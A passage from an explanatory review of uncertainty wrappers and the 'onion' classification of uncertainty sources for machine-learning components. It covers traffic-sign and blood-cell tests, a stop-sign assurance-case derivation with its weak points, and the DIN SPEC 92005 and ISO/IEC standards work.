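A decision tree can give very different uncertainty estimates for nearly identical situations. If it splits cases by whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the estimate may jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these jumps. A random forest averages the estimates of many different trees. The other four methods (fuzzy trees, fuzzy forests, soft trees and soft forests) let a case follow several branches at once, with a weight for each. A pedestrian at 8.76 metres might belong half to a "near" branch and half to a "middle" one.

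They compared the methods on about 400,000 simulated cases. The random forest improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, while the four other methods made it worse, by between 11% and 34%. Reported unreliability changed much more, rising from 0.0007 for the single tree to 0.113 for the random forest. All five methods tended to underestimate the uncertainty and were harder to interpret, because an expert has to follow many paths to explain one estimate.

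The reliability figures may make smooth methods look less reliable than they are. Unreliability is usually calculated by grouping cases with the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's error rate. A single tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, but a smooth method can give almost every case its own. A group of one has an error rate of either 0% or 100%, so even a sensible estimate looks unreliable. The soft tree's results fit this pattern, since unreliability accounts for 0.16238 of its Brier score of 0.16239. The Brier scores themselves do not have this problem, and they give little reason to replace the single tree.

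### A test on blood cells

Jöckel and colleagues tested the wrapper on models with much lower error rates. These small neural networks decide whether a blood cell is a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell, and whether it belongs to one of three subtypes. Their input comes from a laboratory instrument that passes cells through a laser beam one at a time and measures the brightness of fluorescent markers on each. The researchers divided samples from 100 donors, with roughly 65,000 measurements per donor, into 33 for building the trees, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing, and used a confidence level of 99%.

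The simplest wrapper used only the brightness of the markers. The researchers then added other quality factors:

- density, or how many other measurements in the sample have similar values
- homogeneity, or how many cells in the same cluster received the same answer from the model
- percentile, or how the cell's brightness ranks within the sample
- the model's own answer.

The Brier scores show that the best choice depended on the type of cell:

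| Type of cell | Constant estimate | Simplest wrapper | Best wrapper | Factors in the best wrapper, besides the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lymphocytes | 0.00468 | 0.00311 | 0.00255 | Brightness, density |
| B cells | 0.00182 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | Brightness |
| T cells | 0.00097 | 0.00048 | 0.00039 | Brightness |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00656 | 0.00511 | 0.00429 | Brightness, density, homogeneity |

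Density and homogeneity were useful for natural killer cells, on which the model made more errors, but brightness and the model's answer were enough for B and T cells. Percentile ranks made the estimates for natural killer cells worse. For B cells, the wrapper's best score was about 95% lower than the score of a constant estimate, a far larger improvement than for single images of traffic signs.

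The researchers also added up the uncertainties of each donor's cells to give a range for the proportion of each cell type. Suppose the model labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and 9,000 as something else, with an uncertainty of 0.1% each. The estimated number of lymphocytes then ranges from 990 to 1,009. In most test samples the range included the true value, and it was usually wider when the model's error was larger.

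Three samples of natural killer cells show what a high uncertainty can mean:

- In sample 26, the researchers judged that the model was right and the less accurate human labels were wrong.
- In sample 28, two groups of cells overlapped, so the laboratory would need a new blood sample or different markers.
- In sample 18, the model was wrong, and a human could have corrected it by sorting the cells by hand.

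The first is a labelling error, which has no layer in the onion model. The second is a data quality problem, and the third is a model fit problem. The wrapper gave the same kind of warning for all three, and the researchers had to look at plots of the cells to tell them apart.

The range for sample 18 was also too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because cells from the same donor are not independent. The calibration set had 2.3 million measurements but only 33 donors, so it contained little evidence about differences between people for its size.

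### Estimating scope compliance from statistical distance

Like Jöckel and colleagues, Groß and colleagues left out the scope compliance model, so both tests concern *q* and not *s*. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, by researchers from Mannheim, Hull and Fraunhofer IESE, proposes replacing a yes-or-no scope check with a continuous value. The researchers trained a network on clean traffic sign images, then corrupted half of the test images, which reduced the network's accuracy from 99.6% to about 64%. They used features from the network's last layer to measure how far batches of 50 images were from the training data. They then fitted a curve to the results to convert a distance into an expected error rate.

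They rejected any batch with an estimated error rate above 50%. With fog and frost, the corruptions they had used to fit the curve, the best of six distance measures rejected 11 batches, none of them wrongly, and missed one. With two kinds of blur they had not used to fit it, the same measure missed no bad batches but wrongly rejected 5 of 13. In a comparison with a stricter limit of 40%, the new method wrongly rejected 16 batches and missed 15, while the older SafeML method wrongly rejected 72 and missed 97.

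The evidence is thin because most settings had only about eight bad batches at the 50% limit. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The correctly rejected and missed batches should add up to the same total for every distance measure, but with fog and frost the total varies from 8 to 12.

The researchers suggest using their estimate in uncertainty wrappers, but it does not fit the combination formula well. The formula uses the probability of being out of scope, while their method estimates the probability of an error. Suppose fog causes an error rate of 30%, and both the distance method and the decision tree estimate it correctly. Setting both 1 − *s* and *q* to 0.3 gives an uncertainty of 51%, because the formula counts the effect of the fog twice.

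### Other ways to estimate errors by situation

Like wrappers, conformal prediction can add statistical guarantees to an existing model. It gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. However, in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found the wrapper more reliable for single answers.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a more recent method that also estimates error rates by situation, though it does not cite the work on wrappers. Engineers define the situations in advance by combining conditions such as weather and time of day, instead of letting an algorithm find the groups. The system then updates its estimate for each situation as new results arrive from the road, whereas the tests of the wrapper used a fixed calibration set.

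The two methods treat rare situations differently. The test images that Herd and colleagues used included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Their method estimates the chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (observations + 2),

which gives one third, and it marks the estimate as highly uncertain so that engineers know to collect more data. A wrapper that requires 200 samples per leaf would put the truck into a broader group, where one missed detection would hardly affect the error rate. But keeping every situation separate has its own cost. Ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy, which would make their method more like the wrapper's decision tree.

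## Use in safety arguments and standards

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the uncertainty of one output at one moment. Before a car with a sign recogniser goes on sale, its maker also has to show that the recogniser is safe enough across all the driving the car will do. Safety engineers often do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about a system. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and their Fraunhofer IESE colleagues Rasmus Adler and Jan Reich worked out how such an argument could use the layers.

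### A target for a stop-sign detector

Existing safety standards set failure probabilities for whole safety functions but not for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Kläs and colleagues accept that a learned model also fails systematically. They argue that developers can still estimate how often a car will encounter an input on which the model fails, and need to do so because some faults almost certainly remain.

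Their assurance case has two branches. In one, the developers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the other, they show that the probability of failure is below a fixed limit. That limit might come from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, or from a requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. The branches complement each other because a team that easily meets a lenient limit may still be able to make the system much safer at little cost.

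The derivation concerns the fixed number, and its example is a component that checks a single image for a stop sign. False alarms do not count as safety failures, and neither does a missed sign if the component warns that its answer may be wrong. For images that show a stop sign, the probability of a miss without a warning must be at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. Kläs and colleagues chose all the figures for illustration, and none comes from a real detector.

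### From test results to the target

Suppose at first that the car never leaves the target application scope, which is public streets in Germany. The developers then need only a representative set of images with stop signs. Let *m* be the upper bound on the miss rate that they calculate from the test. The condition is

*m* ≤ 0.002.

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.002 would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 images. To be 99.99% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.002, the developers must observe fewer than 149 misses.

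In reality the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Let *b* be the probability that the car is beyond its scope. With the same worst-case assumption as in the wrapper, that every output out there is wrong,

P(miss without warning) ≤ *m*(1 − *b*) + *b*.

Kläs and colleagues set *b* to 0.0005, so the test must show that *m* is at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The right-hand side of the inequality equals 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*), which is the wrapper's formula with averages over the car's use instead of values for a single moment.

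Detecting misses while the car is driving relaxes the requirement. If a wrapper reports high uncertainty, for instance, the car can slow down, hand over to the driver or switch to a less effective algorithm with proven safety. Let *d* be a lower bound on the share of in-scope misses that come with a warning. The inequality becomes

P(miss without warning) ≤ *m*(1 − *b* − *d*) + *b*.

In the example, the component gives a warning for 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the lower bound at the 0.9999 level is only about 0.30. The permitted value of *m* rises to 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021.

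The car can also check whether it is still in scope. If *g* is the share of out-of-scope cases that it detects, then

P(miss without warning) ≤ *m*(1 − *b* − *d*) + *b*(1 − *g*).

Kläs and colleagues assume that trips abroad make up half of the out-of-scope cases and that a GPS check catches 99% of those trips, so *g* is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The permitted value of *m* is now (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / 0.6995, or about 0.0025.

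Finally, some of the labels in the test data may be wrong. Developers can estimate the labelling-error rate *w* by having several people label the same images. Difficult images are probably hard for both people and the model, so Kläs and colleagues make the cautious assumption that every wrong label hides a miss:

true miss rate ≤ miss rate measured on the test data + *w*.

When *w* is 0.001, every limit on the measured rate drops by 0.001. For testing alone, the developers may observe fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The numbers of misses marked "about" in the table below follow from the permitted rates by the same statistical method.

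| Evidence included | Permitted *m* | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Permitted *m* with labelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | Fewer than 149 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use added | 0.0015 | About 106 | 0.0005 |
| Runtime detection of misses added | 0.0021 | About 161 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check added | 0.0025 | About 192 | 0.0015 |

Kläs and colleagues reviewed other assurance frameworks for machine learning and found none that combined these kinds of evidence in one calculation. AMLAS, a guide from the University of York, requires developers to monitor the system in operation and to document shortcomings in the data, but gives no way to include either in a failure probability. Developers can make a system look safer than it is if they leave out scope and labelling errors, and they may have to reject a system that would have met its target if they leave out runtime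 measures.

### Weak points in the derivation

The out-of-scope probability *b* of 0.0005 accounts for a quarter of the permitted risk and rests partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from a fleet's past locations, its recorded images and the rate at which traffic signs have changed, but concede that statistics alone will usually not be enough. Before any runtime measures, raising *b* to 0.001 lowers the permitted *m* from 0.0015 to 0.0010, and if *b* were 0.002, even a detector that never missed a sign would fail.

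They require the experts to be pessimistic enough to match the confidence level. At 0.9999, the experts can be too optimistic in no more than one judgement in 10,000, and nobody has a record of enough similar judgements to check this. The probability also rises over time as sign designs and street scenes become less like the test data. The argument therefore holds only until a chosen date, after which the developers have to renew it.

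GPS can help detect border crossings but not new sign designs. More advanced detectors, such as SafeML, might detect both. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them as a last line of defence, but doubt that anyone can justify a detection rate for them. Developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on a representative sample of in-scope inputs, but they have no such sample of out-of-scope inputs, so they can only compare detectors on out-of-scope examples they have chosen. This is a good reason to leave advanced detectors out of the calculation, but the calculation then treats half of the out-of-scope cases in the example as undetected.

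There is also a small algebraic slip. The detection rate *d* applies only inside the scope, so the derivation should subtract *m* × *d* × (1 − *b*), but it subtracts *m* × *d*. The resulting probability is too low by

*m* × *d* × *b* = 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.0005 = 0.0000003,

or 3 in 10 million. This errs on the unsafe side but makes no practical difference while *b* is small. The confidence level slips slightly too. The bounds on *m* and *d* each hold with a probability of 0.9999, so the guarantee that both hold is only 0.9998.

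A larger problem is that the example's detector would not pass. If it misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.0026, slightly above even the highest limit, 0.0025. A better detector would miss fewer signs, but the developers would then have fewer cases for estimating *d*, and the lower bound on *d* would drop.

The calculation also treats the 100,000 images as independent. If the set contained 30 images of each sign, as the German benchmark does, it would cover only about 3,300 different signs. With each sign counted as one trial, even a detector that missed none of them would have an upper bound of 0.0028, so no result on that set could meet the target. Kläs and colleagues mention correlated data as a threat to the argument but work through only labelling errors.

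Labelling also needs care. In this example, the dangerous errors are real stop signs labelled as something else. A test set made up only of images labelled as stop signs would not contain them, so the developers would also have to recheck the other images. Because stop signs are rare, it matters whether the error rate is calculated over all images or only those that show a stop sign. If 1% of all images show a stop sign and 0.1% of all images are mislabelled stop signs, a tenth of the stop signs are mislabelled.

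These formulas do not penalize false alarms. A component that attached a warning to every answer would never miss a sign without giving a warning, but it would be useless. A manufacturer would therefore need a separate limit on how often the car may slow down or hand over to its driver unnecessarily.

### A different meaning of "data quality"

Kläs and colleagues use the onion model to name the first two terms of their derivation, matching the miss rate inside the scope to model fit and *b* to scope compliance. The last step deals with "data quality", so the derivation seems to cover all three layers of the model.

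In the 2018 classification, the data quality layer was about live inputs, but in the assurance case data quality means the quality of the test data. The developers must not have used this data to build the model, its inputs must represent the target application scope, and its labels must be correct.

The calculation still includes the effects of rain and blur, because a representative sample of German streets includes wet ones and the resulting misses are already part of *m*. Model fit, as Kläs and colleagues use the term here, therefore combines the two inner layers of the 2018 classification, as does the leaf error rate in the wrapper. The missing winter images, which the 2018 classification treated as a scope compliance problem, are now a data quality problem.

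The new division suits an assurance case because each term corresponds to evidence that somebody has to supply. But a safety assessor who knows only the 2018 definitions would misread it, because scope compliance is the only one of the three original layers that still has its own term, and that term no longer covers everything it originally did.

### DIN SPEC 92005

The classification also appears in DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning that the German standards institute DIN (2024) published in English in March 2024. DIN used its PAS procedure, which allows a temporary group of interested organisations to publish a specification without the broad consensus required for a full German standard.

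Clause 4.4 of DIN SPEC 92005 covers sources of uncertainty in machine learning models and includes a figure titled "Overview of sources and layers of uncertainty". The word "layers" suggests Kläs and Vollmer's onion model. Fraunhofer IESE's announcement of the specification, also titled *DIN SPEC 92005*, supports this connection. It lists a "practical classification of sources of uncertainty" among the document's contents and refers readers to Kläs and Vollmer's paper.

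The uncertainty wrapper also appears in the specification. An annex illustrates one of its two use cases, traffic sign recognition, with a diagram of a wrapper and an example decision tree. The headings of the requirements clause include situation awareness, separation of concerns, statistical confidence and independence from the type of model, all of which describe the wrapper well. The specification allows for other approaches too. The annex's other use case is a drone combining data from several sensors as it lands, and a separate annex explains aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the distinction that Kläs and Vollmer had set aside.

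The specification is the most formal recognition the classification has received, but this recognition is not independent. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification and describes himself as "certainly somewhat biased" in recommending it. Fraunhofer IESE links the specification's terminology, overview of methods and classification of sources to publications Kläs wrote or co-wrote.

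### An international successor

An international version, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. Its planned structure closely follows the German specification, with terminology in clause 3, general aspects in clause 4, applications in clause 5, methods in clause 6, requirements in clause 7 and three annexes, the last for use cases.

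The proposal does not mention the three layers. The closest it comes is a warning that training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain of use, which is one way scope compliance can fail. It cites only a textbook and a survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks, neither from Fraunhofer IESE. The layers could still be added in clause 4, where the German specification has its figure, but the two documents' matching outlines do not guarantee this.

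ISO/IEC registered the project on 6 August 2024 at stage 20.00, the start of the drafting phase, and it was still at that stage in mid-2026. According to DIN's project page, a joint group on functional safety and AI is doing the work. One of the group's two parent committees is responsible for IEC 61508, the general safety standard. If the layers remain in the final text, they will therefore reach the engineers who write the safety standards that Kläs and Vollmer found inadequate in 2018.

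### Use outside Fraunhofer IESE

Most of the documented uses of the classification come from Kläs's institute, Fraunhofer IESE, or from projects it took part in. The clearest industrial example is the project with IAV, whose products for controlling vehicle systems increasingly include learned components. According to Fraunhofer IESE, it taught the method to IAV staff in a series of workshops, and the wrapper estimated uncertainty from the model, the input and the application context. The institute says that developers can use such estimates to find risky situations during development, and that a running system can use them to avoid always assuming the worst case. It has published no measurements from the project, so the example shows that a company was interested in the method but not that the method made its product safer.

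Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), of the Munich research institute fortiss, use a similar division without citing the 2018 paper. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, they combine uncertainty from the model, the data and the environment for a self-parking car.

Their method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. They turn this chain of causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. While the car drives, the system enters the current conditions into the network and calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector.

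The three sources resemble the onion's layers but divide uncertainty differently. Data uncertainty concerns how well the dataset covers the relevant scenarios, which Kläs and Vollmer would have placed under scope compliance. The environment category includes rain and fog as well as the limits of the conditions for which engineers designed the system, so it combines live image quality with scope. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the calculation in a driving simulator but do not compare its confidence values with the detector's actual error rate. Their work therefore supports the general idea of combining several sources of uncertainty at runtime but provides no evidence for these particular boundaries.

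A recent survey suggests that no classification has been widely adopted. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed 186 studies of systems, such as cars, drones and power grids, in which software controls physical processes. They found 16 categories of uncertainty with overlapping names, and called on researchers to establish a common taxonomy of sources and publish rules for distinguishing the categories. Kläs and Vollmer asked for something similar eight years earlier, but the survey does not cite their paper.

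The omission is only weak evidence that the paper has been neglected. Khan and colleagues concentrated on selected software engineering venues and covered a much wider class of systems, so they could easily have missed a position paper from an AI safety workshop. They did include a study co-written by Torsten Bandyszak and Thorsten Weyer, who also worked with Kläs and Jöckel on the 2021 book chapter about uncertainty in collaborative embedded systems.

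Their findings also pose a problem for any scheme that assigns each source of uncertainty to a separate stage of a project. Of the 185 studies they could place in the life cycle, 59 dealt with uncertainty that arises in both development and operation. They recommend that researchers report how one source leads to another, from the environment through the sensors and the model to the safety claim, instead of listing sources as if they were independent. Kläs and Vollmer's onion model cannot show such links. The stop-sign derivation includes a few, since a warning from the wrapper offsets a miss by the model, but it still treats the out-of-scope probability and the labelling-error rate as separate numbers that somebody has to estimate in advance.
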